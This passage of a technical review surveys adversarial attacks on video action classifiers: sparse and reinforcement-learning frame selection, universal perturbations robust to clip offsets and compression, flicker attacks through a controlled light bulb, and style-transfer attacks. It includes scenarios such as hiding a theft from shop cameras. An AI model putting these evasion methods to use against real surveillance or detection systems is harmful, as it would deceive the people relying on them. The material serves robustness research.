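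Xu and colleagues criticise this ranking as imprecise because deleting a frame changes the input so much. The attack actually restores the clean frame rather than deleting it, but the criticism is still partly valid, because replacing a frame of one video with a frame of another changes the input far more than the final perturbation will. The black-box version of the superpixel attack ranks frames using inputs that are even less like a normal video. It shows the model one frame at a time, with all the others set to zero, and ranks the frames by the score for the wrong class.

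Choosing frames saved the heuristic attack few queries at best. On C3D and UCF-101, the median number of queries fell about 9%, from 17,998 when the attack used all frames to 16,292 when it chose frames. On LRCN, an image network with an LSTM, the median rose from 12,360 to 14,714. The attack saved 27% to 32% in all four tests only when it was also limited to the most eye-catching regions of each frame. In targeted attacks, choosing frames raised the number of queries in three of four tests, and about 40% of the queries were used to choose the frames.

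With frame selection alone, the attack still changed 12 or 13 frames of each 16-frame clip, leaving 17% to 27% of the frames clean. In a trial on 30 videos without the bound on the average change, it changed only about 2.6 frames, but the average change in the selected areas doubled from 4 levels to 8.

### Agents that learn which frames to attack

Later attacks choose frames with reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called the agent, by rewarding choices that turn out well. Yan, Wei and Li (2020), in *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the choice of frames should depend on how the attack is going. Their agent uses features of all 16 frames to give each frame a probability of selection, and the attack perturbs the selected frames. The agent's reward is higher if the perturbation is small and lower if the attack needs over 30,000 queries. The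 reward also increases when the selected frames differ from one another and represent the video well. On C3D and UCF-101, this attack changed about 6 of 16 frames, leaving 63% clean.

Their own variant is a good test of the argument. It trains the agent beforehand, without feedback from the attack, and fixes the share of clean frames. The version with feedback made smaller changes on average in three of four tests, but needed more queries in all four. Against C3D on HMDB-51, it took 24,949 queries, compared with 10,728 for the variant and 11,871 for the heuristic attack. Feedback therefore seems more useful to an attacker who wants a small perturbation than to one who can make few queries.

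Wang, Sha and Yang (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models*, train an agent to choose frames, which the heuristic attack does by sorting. The agent restores one clean frame at a time, earns a point if the label stays wrong, and loses a point for picking the same frame twice. On C3D and UCF-101, the attack needed 4,173 queries on average, whereas the heuristic attack needed 49,649 in the same experiment. Most of that gap comes from a newer method of estimating gradients, which cut the queries from 54,314 to 13,306 when applied to all frames. Choosing frames and regions accounts for the rest. Training the agent took another 17,600 queries, which the attacker would recover after about 2 videos in this test, or 11 on C3D and HMDB-51.

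Other attacks use one agent for frames and another for regions. *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (Wei, Wang and Yan, 2023) introduced this design in an attack called AstFocus. In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025), the first agent decides whether to include each frame, and the second picks a large patch in the frame and then a smaller patch inside it. The attack adds noise, blur or dead pixels to the chosen patches until the label changes, then removes the distortion wherever the label stays wrong without it.

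The table lists untargeted attacks on C3D and UCF-101. The figures for the heuristic attack are medians, and the others are averages.

| Attack | Queries per video | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic, frames only | 16,292 | 100% |
| Heuristic, frames and regions | 12,940 | 100% |
| Yan and colleagues | 9,402 | 86% |
| AstFocus, from Ramesh Babu and colleagues' comparison | 4,224 | 90% |
| Wang and colleagues, excluding training | 4,173 | 100% |
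| Ramesh Babu and colleagues, three kinds of distortion | 1,783 to 2,829 | 81% to 96% |

The downward trend is probably real, but the size of each step isn't reliable. Yan and colleagues, for instance, measured the heuristic attack at 13,610 queries and 79% success on this model and dataset. They stopped every attack at 30,000 queries, while Wang and colleagues let the heuristic attack run until the average change fell to 3 levels or it had completed 1,000 iterations. Ramesh Babu and colleagues list the same attack at 14,160 queries and 30% success, although they state a limit of 10,000 queries. They also list a 63% success rate for a version of Yan and colleagues' attack, but that figure appears to be its share of clean frames. They don't report how many queries they used to train their own agents.

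### Do viewers notice?

Changing fewer frames can make an attack easier to see. An attack on a few frames typically needs a larger change in each one, and that change appears and vanishes as the video plays. Hwang and colleagues cite research showing that people notice artefacts that change over time more easily than static ones. They raise this as an objection to Pony and colleagues' flickering attack, but it also applies to a perturbation in a single frame, since that changes over time too.

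The usual measure of visibility averages the change over the whole video, including unchanged frames, so it understates the change in the frames that were attacked. On C3D and UCF-101, Yan and colleagues report an average of 2.4 levels for their attack and 4.3 for an attack on all frames. Their attack changes only 37% of the frames, so the average within those frames is about 6.6 levels. Yan and colleagues, like most of the others, call their perturbations imperceptible, but they support this with averages and printed frames, and a printed frame can't show whether the video flickers.

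Only Hwang and colleagues report a test with human viewers, from which they conclude that their one-frame attack is inconspicuous. They also point out that the frame is on screen for just 33 or 40 milliseconds, but a short duration doesn't by itself make a change hard to see, since people easily see a camera flash that lasts a few milliseconds. The size of the change also matters. A change of 4 levels is small, and it was enough to fool I3D 95% of the time.

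That result doesn't apply to attacks that change 6 or 12 frames by larger amounts. Their perturbations also look different in the original file than in the clip. The heuristic attack and both single-agent attacks sample 16 evenly spaced frames from the whole video, or about one frame in 11 of an average UCF-101 recording. Unless the attacker also alters the frames in between, even an attack on all 16 would appear during playback as single-frame flashes, about two per second. A program that compares neighbouring frames might also detect them.

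## Can one perturbation work when the attacker does not know where a clip begins?

Even an attacker with white-box access can't predict where a live classifier's next clip will begin. The same frame may come first, fifth or last in its clip, and a perturbation computed for one position may fail in another.

### The sliding window

Three settings determine the clips: the window size (the number of frames in a clip), the stride (how many frames the window moves each time) and the starting point. C3D's window is 16 frames. With a stride of 8 and a start at frame 1, the clips cover frames 1 to 16, 9 to 24, 17 to 32 and so on.

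The attacker also has no time to compute a perturbation for each clip, since most of a clip's frames have already reached the classifier by the time the last one arrives. Li and colleagues therefore use a universal perturbation, which is computed in advance and meant to work on many unseen videos. It has 16 frames, p₁ to p₁₆, which the attacker adds to the stream in a loop. A clip that starts at p₉ receives p₉ to p₁₆ followed by p₁ to p₈, an offset of 8. If successive clips start 16 frames apart (a stride of 16), the offset stays the same for the whole stream. With a stride of 8, it alternates between two values, so even an attacker who guesses the starting point correctly has the wrong offset in every second clip.

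Li and colleagues tested how much a frame's perturbation depends on its position in the clip, using a multi-step gradient-sign attack on C3D with videos from UCF-101. They cut 16 overlapping clips around the same frame, so that it appeared once in each position, and compared its perturbations across the clips. They used normalised correlation, which is 1 for two perturbations that differ only in scale and 0 for two unrelated ones. The correlation between the perturbations at positions 5 and 9 was 0.39.

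If every value had moved by the full budget, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that the two perturbations had the same sign at about 70% of the values and opposite signs at the rest. The perturbation for position 5 would then raise the loss in position 9 by roughly 39% as much as the perturbation made for position 9. Position may not explain the whole gap, because the clip with the frame in position 9 starts four frames earlier. Four of its 16 frames are therefore different, and their content also affects the gradient.

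A low correlation doesn't prove that a perturbation will fail, because many different perturbations can fool the same network. But Li and colleagues also tested the attack directly, and its success fell as the offset grew, then rose again towards 15, where the loop is only one frame out of line. On one clip of the class "apply lipstick", a universal perturbation worked at offsets 0, 1, 2 and 15 and failed at the other twelve. Li and colleagues had already trained it on clips cut at all possible positions, which prepares a perturbation for any 16 frames of video but not for having its own frames cut into two parts and joined in the wrong order.

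### Training at every offset

Li and colleagues include the wrong frame orders in training. A neural network called the generator turns 100 random numbers into a 16-frame perturbation and limits each value to 10 brightness levels up or down. A cyclic shift then moves some frames from the end to the front. C3D classifies a training clip with the shifted perturbation added, and training adjusts the generator's weights according to the result while C3D's weights stay fixed. If every shifted version works, the attacker can start the loop at any time.

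The classifier must also still label most other actions correctly. Li and colleagues give the example of a shoplifter who wants a shop's cameras to miss the theft. Nobody knows when the theft will happen, so the attacker has to perturb the whole stream, and if the system then mislabels ordinary customers too, someone may investigate. A universal perturbation trained only to cause errors left 45.2% of the clips from other classes correctly labelled. It changed the label "baby crawling" to "cutting in kitchen", for example.

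The loss therefore has two parts, one for the class the attacker wants to hide (the target class, in Li and colleagues' sense) and one for all the others:

$$\min_G\;\sum_{o=0}^{15}\Big[\lambda\sum_{x\in\text{target}}-\log\big(1-p_y(x+R_o(G(z)))\big)\;+\sum_{x\in\text{others}}-\log p_y(x+R_o(G(z)))\Big]$$

G(z) is the generator's output for the random numbers z, R_o shifts it by o frames, and p_y is the score for the clip's correct class. If that score is 0.9, a target clip adds 2.3 to the loss (with λ = 1) and a clip from another class adds 0.1. At a score of 0.1, the two figures swap. The weight λ sets how much hiding the target class matters relative to sparing the others. The formula sums over all 16 offsets, but the training can draw one at random each time, as Li, Neupane and colleagues (2019) describe in their slides for *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations against Real-time Video Classification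 Systems*. Over many steps, this has the same effect on average.

The table compares this perturbation with one trained on the same two-part loss but without shifting. The attack figures are averages over all offsets.

| Target class | Target clips mislabelled, without shifting | Target clips mislabelled, with shifting | Other clips correct before the attack | Other clips correct, with shifting |
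|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Apply lipstick" (UCF-101) | 68.26% | 84% | 91.8% | 87.52% |
| "Sliding hand right" (Jester) | 52.42% | 85.14% | 90.4% | 81.03% |
| "Shaking hands" (Jester) | 57.78% | 79.03% | 89.9% | 57.78% |

Li and colleagues list the two UCF-101 figures for the shifted perturbation, 84% and 87.52%, in opposite orders in two places. The order in the table, which gives 84% for the target class, is almost certainly right. They write that the unshifted perturbation, when perfectly aligned, did slightly better on target clips than the shifted one, and it fooled C3D on 84.49% of them. An average of 87.52% for the shifted perturbation on that class would be hard to reconcile with this. The figure of 57.78% also appears with two meanings, as the table shows, and one of them may be a copying error.

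Training for every offset lowers the attack's success rate very little when the clips are aligned, and raises the average success rate by 16 to 33 percentage points. The comparison is particularly fair for "sliding hand right", because Li and colleagues chose λ so that both versions left about the same share of other gestures unaffected. The success rates include clips that C3D got wrong before the attack, but these were only 4.5% of the "apply lipstick" clips, 12.9% for "sliding hand right" and 6.3% for "shaking hands".

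How well the attack stays hidden depends on the class. Suppose one clip in 100 shows the target action. At the UCF-101 rates, C3D mislabels about 8 of the other 99 clips without any attack and 12 with it, an increase an operator could easily overlook. The universal perturbation without the second part of the loss would cause about 54 errors. For "shaking hands", though, the attack raises the errors from about 10 to 42, if 57.78% is the right figure. An operator would probably notice a system that gets four clips in ten wrong, although Li and colleagues call the stealth in this case reasonably high.

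### One frame, repeated

If all 16 frames of the perturbation are the same, shifting it in time makes no difference. Li and colleagues also tested such a perturbation, using a generator that produces a single frame, which they copied 16 times. Changing the window size or stride doesn't affect it either. They suggest an attacker could even put it on a transparent foil and stick it to the camera lens.

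On UCF-101, the repeated frame did about as well as the moving perturbation. Li and colleagues report 87.58% for the target class and 83.37% for the others, but they may have swapped these figures, as they did those for the moving perturbation in the same passage. If so, the two perturbations differ by less than one percentage point on both measures. Otherwise, the repeated frame fooled C3D on more of the target clips but left fewer of the others unaffected, by about four points each.

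This fits other evidence suggesting that UCF-101's labels depend mostly on appearance. An attack that adds the same faint picture to every frame can still alter motion features, because the network responds differently to an altered background. But the added picture doesn't move, and on this dataset the attack apparently worked without any movement. The moving perturbation also supports this, since its frames came out looking alike even though training allowed them to differ. Cyclic shifting may be part of the reason, because a perturbation with similar frames works more easily at every offset. On Jester, however, the same training produced perturbations that changed much more over time.

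The results on Jester are less consistent. For "sliding hand right", the repeated frame fooled C3D on 84.64% of target clips, almost the same as the moving perturbation's 85.14%. It fell behind only for "shaking hands", with 70.92% against 79.03%, and it also left slightly fewer of the other gestures correct (54.83%). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the neighbouring classes. "Sliding hand right" closely resembles "sliding two fingers right", so the attack can change the label without disturbing the motion information the network has extracted, whereas no other gesture moves like "shaking hands".

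That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one gesture of each kind. It also means that choosing a dataset that depends on motion isn't enough to show that an attack disrupts the model's use of time. The wrong label matters too, because an attack that changes the prediction from a hand sliding right to two fingers sliding right may only have changed what the hand looks like.

Attackers have other ways to avoid synchronisation. Pony and colleagues made a version of their colour offsets that works from any starting point, and *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2023) uses still images and an image model to make universal perturbations for video. Leaving most frames clean is harder in a stream. *Universal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* (Li and Wang) proposes an attack that is both sparse and universal, but Hwang and colleagues found that this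 kind of perturbation needs more iterations and a larger budget than one made for a single video. A sparse perturbation must also fall on a vulnerable frame. In a 32-frame I3D clip, the vulnerable positions are four frames apart, so an attacker who doesn't know the starting point would have to perturb four consecutive frames in every 32 to be sure of reaching one.

### U3D: a perturbation from a few numbers

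Li and colleagues' generator can set each of the 602,112 values separately. U3D, an attack by Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, sets only three or five numbers and computes the rest from a formula. The formula comes from computer graphics, where programs use such "procedural noise" to draw natural-looking textures. One version of U3D uses Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern P, and adds up several layers of it:

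$$N(x,y,t)=\sum_{\ell=0}^{\Lambda}P\Big(\frac{2^{\ell}x}{\lambda_x},\frac{2^{\ell}y}{\lambda_y},\frac{2^{\ell}t}{\lambda_t}\Big),\qquad \text{noise}=\sin(2\pi\phi N)$$

The three wavelengths λ stretch the pattern across width, height and time. Each further layer varies twice as fast as the one before. The sine keeps the result within fixed bounds, and φ controls how many light and dark bands it produces. The attacker chooses the wavelengths, Λ and φ. A long wavelength in time makes the pattern drift slowly, so a shift of one frame changes it very little. The other version uses Gabor noise, which adds up small patches of waves in random directions, and the attacker chooses three numbers for it.

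Xie and colleagues choose these settings using a surrogate model, a network the attacker owns, and need no queries to the system under attack. They try many settings at once and move each one towards the best found so far, a method called particle swarm optimisation. A setting scores well if its noise greatly changes the features in the surrogate's layers, averaged over a set of videos and over shifts in time. Averaging over shifts serves the same purpose as Li and colleagues' cyclic training.

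With C3D as the surrogate, 500 videos from HMDB-51 and a budget of 8 levels, the Gabor version of U3D fooled C3D on 85.4% of UCF-101 videos and I3D on 82.9%. The Perlin version reached 82.6% and 80.4%. Much of this success comes from the texture of the noise. U3D noise with randomly chosen settings fooled the two networks on 43.2% and 40.3% of the videos, while noise with the same budget but drawn independently for each value fooled them on 5.3% and 1.7%.

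Xie and colleagues list success rates of 80.2% on C3D and 54.4% on I3D for the perturbation of Li and colleagues. These can't be for the version that spares other classes, because it leaves most of UCF-101 correctly labelled. Presumably Xie and colleagues trained the perturbation without the second part of the loss, which U3D also lacks. An attacker who wants to hide only one action therefore can't use U3D as it stands.

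There is only limited evidence that U3D works from any starting point. Xie and colleagues added the noise at ten different times in each video, half a second apart, and the success rates were at most 1.8 percentage points lower than before. But classification also began at the first perturbed frame, so the noise and the first clip always started together. Later clips would be out of step with the noise only if the stride wasn't a multiple of its 16-frame loop. The results show that U3D works on different parts of a video, which is useful to an attacker, but Li and colleagues tested the clip-boundary problem more directly by trying all 16 offsets.

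### What survives between the file and the network

A perturbation that works at every offset can still get lost when the system decompresses, samples and resizes the video.

The way a classifier samples frames can help or hurt the attacker. According to *Adversarially Robust Frame Sampling with Bounded Irregularities* (2020), a cloud service for labelling videos originally read only the first frame of every second. An attacker who inserted unrelated images at that rate got labels for those images alone, although they made up only about 4% of a video at 25 frames per second. The paper proposes sampling at slightly irregular times, which an attacker can't predict.

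A different sampling rate would also disrupt a looped perturbation. If the classifier takes every second frame, it receives p₁, p₃, p₅ and so on to p₁₅, then p₁ again, a sequence that cyclic training doesn't cover. A perturbation that repeats one frame would be unchanged, and slowly drifting noise would drift twice as fast. These are only predictions. Li and colleagues varied the offset and Xie and colleagues varied the time of insertion, but neither group tested a change of frame rate.

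When a program halves the width and height of a frame by averaging 2×2 blocks of pixels, independent random changes of ±8 levels shrink to a typical size of 4, while a change that is the same across each block keeps its full size. Coarse patterns should therefore survive resizing better than fine ones. Cropping can misalign a perturbation in space, just as an unknown clip start can in time, because a perturbation made for one 112×112 square doesn't fit a square a few pixels to the left.

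The usual remedy resembles cyclic shifting. *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020), which attacks programs that detect faked faces, averages the loss over a set of operations that the video may go through, such as shrinking and enlarging a frame, and looks for a perturbation that works after all of them:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[L(f(\tau(x+\delta)),y)\big]$$

Here τ is one of the operations, drawn at random, and L is the loss for an untargeted attack. *Protecting Your Video Content* (2025) uses a similar method against a video language model, which describes videos in words. Once the attack's computation included downsizing and smoothing, its perturbations still disrupted the descriptions after the video was reduced from 224×224 to 112×112 pixels, and after a filter averaged neighbouring pixels. This suggests that the method might also work against a classifier, though this experiment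 did not test one.

Compression is probably the hardest step to survive. Common codecs such as H.264 predict each frame from others, store the differences as patterns ranging from coarse to fine, and round them, usually most heavily for the finest patterns. This discards faint, fine-grained perturbations, but slightly shifted pixels are encoded like ordinary picture content. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) reports that frames with only an additive perturbation may stop fooling the classifier after compression, whereas its own attack, which also shifts pixels, survived the compression of short videos.

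*Protecting Your Video Content* also reports that its perturbations survived conversion from one file format to another. But the conversion used FFV1, a lossless codec that discards no detail, so the result is little evidence of whether the perturbations would survive the compression that video platforms and cameras normally use.

Xie and colleagues ran the most realistic test. One computer, acting as a camera, sent video to a second that ran the classifier. A third intercepted the stream, decoded it, added U3D noise and encoded it again with H.264 at about 350 kilobits per second. For a 320×240 video at 25 frames per second, that leaves less than 0.2 bits per pixel, compared with 24 in the uncompressed frames. The whole process took 14 to 17 milliseconds per frame on five UCF-101 videos, fast enough to keep up with the stream. The attack changed the label in 44 of 50 trials on these videos.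 In 49 of another 50 trials, on five surveillance videos, it defeated a system that detects unusual events.

The success rates are about the same as without compression, which suggests that smooth noise survives H.264 well. But each set of 50 trials reused the same five videos with ten different perturbations, so the results could differ considerably on another five. Li and colleagues' attacker may not face compression at all, because malware between the decoder and the classifier can add the perturbation to frames that are already decompressed.

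## How is a change that unfolds over time kept from being seen?

A perturbation that survives compression and resizing can still fail if a viewer notices it. Most attack papers estimate visibility with measures designed for still images, comparing each attacked frame with its original and averaging the scores. Flicker is a change from one frame to the next, so this average can miss it.

### What the usual measures leave out

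The simplest measure is the mean absolute perturbation, the average size of the change to each value. PSNR expresses the mean squared change on a logarithmic scale, where a higher value means a smaller change. The steady and alternating perturbations of 2/255 have equal norms, the same mean absolute perturbation (0.78% of the pixel range) and the same PSNR (42.1 decibels). In the benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, the average PSNR of the attacks on each model lies between 41.9 and 46.3 decibels. The alternating perturbation falls within this range, so PSNR would not distinguish its flicker of 12.5 cycles per second from an ordinary attack.

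SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of two frames in brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 if the frames are identical. Adding the same offset to every pixel doesn't alter the contrast or the pattern, so only the brightness term responds:

$$\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C}$$

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the window's average brightness in the two frames, and C is a small constant, usually 6.5 for 8-bit video. In a mid-grey window of brightness 128, an offset of 2 levels gives an SSIM of 0.9999. An offset of 40 levels, about 16% of the range, gives 0.96 if it brightens the window and 0.93 if it darkens it. The benchmark's average SSIMs range from 0.91 to 0.96, so a mid-grey scene whose brightness jumped up and down by 40 levels could score as well as a typical attack. The same offset would lower SSIM more in a dark scene.

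LPIPS passes both frames through a trained image network and measures how much the network's features differ, with a value of 0 for identical frames. It too scores each frame separately.

VMAF, which Netflix developed with university partners to judge compressed video, does take some account of time. It combines features into a score using a model trained on viewers' ratings. According to *SpatioTemporal Feature Integration and Model Fusion for Full Reference Video Quality Assessment* (2018), only one of the six features concerns time, and it measures differences in brightness between frames. *motion feature*, a page in the video company Fora Soft's handbook, explains that this feature adjusts how much damage within frames lowers the score, depending on the pace of the action. In 2017, a developer commenting on a motion filter for FFmpeg's *avfilter* library thought that the feature used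 only the original video. If so, it has the same value for the steady and the alternating perturbation, and flicker can lower the score only through features that treat each frame separately.

Viewing conditions also matter. Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *VMAF v1*, which announces a revised version of the metric, that the standard model assumes a 1920×1080 display viewed from three times its height, so one degree of the visual field covers about 60 pixels. A 112×112 frame would then span less than two degrees, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. A score computed on such small frames is a poor guide to how the video would look when enlarged.

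Which attacks rank as most visible also depends on the measure. In Plinskiy and colleagues' averages for 19 models, attacks on ILA have the worst SSIM. Attacks on TimeSformer have the worst VMAF but the median SSIM.

An informal test, the University of Cambridge's *V8 — Controlled Temporal Artifact Screening* (2026), suggests how far such measures can diverge when damage changes over time. It applied ten kinds of damage to a two-second clip and scored the results with ColorVideoVDP, a model of human vision that also accounts for changes over time. On its scale, 10 means no visible difference. The table compares a flicker, which brightens and dims the whole picture, with noise that adds new grain to every frame.

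| Measure | Brightness flicker | Grainy noise | Rated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute perturbation | 5.4% | 5.3% | About equal |
| SSIM | 0.970 | 0.667 | Noise |
| LPIPS | 0.011 | 0.238 | Noise |
| ColorVideoVDP | 7.60 | 8.95 | Flicker |

This result comes from a single clip, and the ColorVideoVDP scores are predictions, not ratings from viewers. But it is plausible, because people are less sensitive to fine grain that changes quickly than to a whole picture that brightens and dims.

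### One colour offset per frame

The flickering attack by Pony and colleagues applies one colour offset to each frame (3T numbers for a clip of T frames) and limits the resulting flicker. A single frame shows only a uniform tint, which a viewer might attribute to the lighting or the camera. Pony and colleagues spread the perturbation over all frames because they expect viewers to notice a change confined to a few.

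For one video x with the correct label y, the attack minimises:

$$\lambda\big(\beta_1D_1(\delta)+\beta_2D_2(\delta)\big)+\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)$$

$$D_1=\frac{1}{3T}\sum_{t,c}\delta_{tc}^2$$

$$D_2=\frac{1}{3T}\sum_{t,c}\Big[(\delta_{t+1,c}-\delta_{tc})^2+(\delta_{t+1,c}-2\delta_{tc}+\delta_{t-1,c})^2\Big]$$

D₁ is the thickness penalty, which grows with the size of the offsets. D₂ is the roughness penalty. Its first term is the squared difference between neighbouring frames, which viewers perceive as flicker. The second term is the squared difference between successive differences, which is large when the offset spikes or suddenly reverses. Both terms treat the clip as a loop and compare the last frame with the first. The weights β₁ and β₂ set the balance between the penalties and are both 0.5 in most experiments.

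The loss ℓ falls to zero once a wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's by a small margin, for example 0.05. Lowering the correct class's score further doesn't reduce the loss, so the penalties can shrink the perturbation until the gap between the scores is about to drop below the margin. In one run, the label changed at iteration 40, while the offsets were still growing. By iteration 600, the gap had settled at 0.05, and the offsets had become smaller and smoother.

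Pony and colleagues report two related measures, both as percentages of the pixel range. Thickness is the mean absolute perturbation, and roughness is the mean absolute change in the offset from one frame to the next. The steady perturbation of 2/255 has a thickness of 0.78% and a roughness of zero. The alternating one has the same thickness but a roughness of 1.57%, because its offset changes by 4 levels at every frame. In squared brightness levels, D₁ is 4 for both. D₂ is 0 for the steady version and 80 for the alternating one, with 16 from the first differences and 64 from the second differences.

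The penalty is much lower for slow changes. An offset that rises and falls smoothly once every 25 frames (one second at 25 frames per second) has a D₂ of about 0.27, which is 300 times smaller than that of the alternating perturbation with the same mean square.

D₂ is only a rough model of human vision. It keeps rising as the flicker gets faster, whereas people are most sensitive to flicker at around 10 cycles per second, depending on the brightness. At 25 frames per second this hardly matters, because the fastest possible flicker is 12.5 cycles per second. But at 60 frames per second the penalty would be heaviest at 30 cycles per second, where people are much less sensitive.

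Roughness is also a poor guide for comparing the visibility of perturbations with different patterns within the frame. In the University of Cambridge test, the grainy noise changed by 7.1% of the range from frame to frame and the brightness flicker by 1.1%, yet ColorVideoVDP rated the flicker as more visible. This problem doesn't arise for uniform colour offsets, which have no pattern within the frame.

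### Thin and rough, or thick and smooth

To illustrate the trade-off, Pony and colleagues ran two attacks on one video of a person juggling balls, each using only one penalty. They picked a video that was hard to attack so that the perturbations would be large enough to compare.

| Penalty used | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness only | 2.97% | 4.84% |
| Roughness only | 7.45% | 2.20% |

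Both perturbations changed I3D's label. The thin one altered the brightness by about 8 levels on average and changed by 12 levels from one frame to the next. The thick one altered the brightness by 19 levels but changed by fewer than 6 between frames. With the roughness penalty alone, a constant tint goes unpenalized however strong it is, so it isn't surprising that this perturbation came out thicker. In an example in the paper's appendix, thickness also rose, from 0.87% to 1.66%, while roughness fell from 1.24% to 0.6%.

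Pony and colleagues found the thicker, smoother perturbation less noticeable, even though it was two and a half times worse by mean absolute perturbation. They describe no formal test with viewers, and the judgement appears to be their own, but they published the videos so that others can judge for themselves. Their finding agrees with the research on changing artefacts that Hwang and colleagues cite, but one video can't establish how much extra thickness a viewer will tolerate in return for less roughness.

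### From one video to every video

Pony and colleagues tested the single-video attack on several hundred Kinetics-400 videos. They also computed offsets for whole classes, for all videos, and for all videos with an unknown starting point, using random cyclic shifts in training much as Li and colleagues did.

| Offsets computed for | Success rate | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
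| One class (average of 100 classes) | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| Any video | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Any video, unsynchronised | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

Most of the increase in thickness comes from extending the perturbation from one video to other videos of the same action. Extending it to all 400 classes adds relatively little more.

Even the single-video offsets, which average 2.6 brightness levels, may be visible. The mildest brightness flicker in the University of Cambridge test changed by 0.26% from frame to frame, about a third of the roughness in the first row, and ColorVideoVDP still scored it at 9.02, about one point below a perfect match. This comparison is only suggestive, because visibility also depends on the speed of the flicker and the content of the video.

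The universal perturbation is no longer small. Its thickness of 15.5% means that values change by 40 levels on average, five times the largest change that Plinskiy and colleagues' benchmark allows to any single value. Pony and colleagues accept that viewers can see it, and suggest using it where nobody is watching or where viewers would see the flicker without suspecting an attack.

Changes this large may also cause a wrong label simply by damaging the video, so it's important to know how often random flicker fools the classifier. Pony and colleagues tested this on I3D with four caps on the size of each offset. In one comparison, they shuffled the computed offsets across frames and colours, which leaves the thickness and every norm unchanged.

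| Largest offset allowed | Computed flicker | Same offsets, shuffled | Uniformly random offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the range | 26.2% | 11.9% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 22.9% | 14.2% |
| 15% | 78.1% | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 42.0% | 32.1% |

Random offsets that always took one extreme or the other did a little better, with 48.0% at the highest cap. Strong flicker alone therefore achieves about half of the universal attack's success rate. The other half depends on how the offsets are arranged, which is good evidence that the attack exploits how I3D combines frames and colours. At the 5% cap, which is still above the usual budget of 8 levels, the computed flicker fooled the network on only about a quarter of the videos.

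### A light bulb in the room

Because the attack changes a whole frame at once, an attacker can attempt it by changing the room's lighting with a lamp. Pony and colleagues set up a camera, a person performing actions in front of it, and a coloured LED bulb that a computer controlled over Wi-Fi. The camera recorded 25 frames per second, and I3D classified the latest 90 frames twice a second. The attacker needs no access to the video file or stream, but computing the offsets still requires white-box access to the network.

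Pony and colleagues had to make several adjustments to produce the pattern with a light bulb. Some offsets are negative, and a bulb can't take light away, so they ran it at about half its maximum brightness before the attack, which let them dim it as well as brighten it. The bulb takes time to change colour, so the pattern had to be smooth. They also calibrated the colours, because the bulb's red, green and blue didn't match the camera's, and each partly affected the other two. Finally, the pattern had to work from any starting point.

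In the first version of the experiment, Pony and colleagues recorded a scene without the attack, computed offsets for that recording, and played them through the bulb in a similar scene, where the person stood differently and wore different clothes. I3D's prediction changed from "ironing" to "drawing" during the attack and returned to "ironing" afterwards. Both changes were delayed because replacing all 90 frames of the clip takes 3.6 seconds. Pony and colleagues say that even a small perturbation was very effective here. The second version used universal offsets that required no knowledge of the scene, and viewers could see the flicker.

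Pony and colleagues present only example videos and a plot of the scores for the ironing scene. They don't give a success rate or say how many actions, people or rooms they tried, so the experiment shows that the attack can work with a real lamp and camera but not how often it does. The digital attack adds the same offset to every pixel, but a lamp brightens a nearby white wall far more than a dark shirt or a distant corner. Outside the experiment, daylight would weaken the effect, and a camera that adjusts its exposure and colour balance automatically might cancel part of a slow change.

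### Changing the style of the video

A viewer may see a change without finding it suspicious. *StyleFool* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) relies on this and drops the norm limit on the difference from the original. Its black-box attack gives the video the colours and textures of another picture while keeping the video's people and objects recognisable.

The attack first chooses a style picture from a large collection of video frames, because famous paintings, the usual choice in style transfer, would make the video look obviously artificial. It finds three typical colours for the video's first frame and for each candidate picture, then picks the candidate whose colours are closest to the frame's. In a targeted attack, the choice also depends on how confidently the classifier assigns a video made by repeating the candidate to the target class.

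Next, the attack computes a restyled video by minimising a sum of four losses. The content loss keeps the features that an image network extracts close to those of the original, while the style loss matches the correlations between features to those of the style picture. A third loss smooths each frame. The fourth limits changes over time:

$$L_{\text{temporal}}=\frac{1}{HWC}\,O_{i+1}\,\big\|x^s_{i+1}-\mathcal W(x^s_i)\big\|^2$$

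Here xˢᵢ is frame i of the restyled video. W shifts its pixels along the optical flow, to where they should be in the next frame, and O leaves out areas that were hidden in the earlier frame. When an arm moves, for example, its new colour should move with it. Pony and colleagues' roughness penalty works without accounting for motion because every pixel in a frame gets the same offset.

The restyled video may already fool the classifier, as it did for more than half of the UCF-101 videos in untargeted attacks on C3D. For the others, the attack adds noise of up to 5% of the pixel range, using queries to the classifier as a guide. Targeted attacks start from the video that contained the style picture and move it towards the restyled video while keeping the target label.

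StyleFool succeeded on all 100 videos in each of eight tests, on C3D and I3D with two datasets. For untargeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, it needed 3,811 queries on average, while Cao and colleagues measured 12,646 for V-BAD, the earlier attack that searches within a chosen subspace. StyleFool needs fewer queries partly because it can change the video much more overall. V-BAD has to stay close to the original video, but StyleFool only has to stay close to a version it has already changed freely.

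In targeted attacks, it's harder to keep the video natural while using few queries. On UCF-101, attacks with a randomly chosen style took an average of 52,285 queries. Choosing the style by colour alone took 77,642, while choosing it only by the classifier's confidence took 55,534 and produced oddities such as blue leaves. Using both criteria took 44,096. Raising the noise limit in the last stage from 5% to 20% saved far more queries. In the main test on C3D and UCF-101, it cut the average from 65,066 to 6,553, but a second video then became visible on top of the first.

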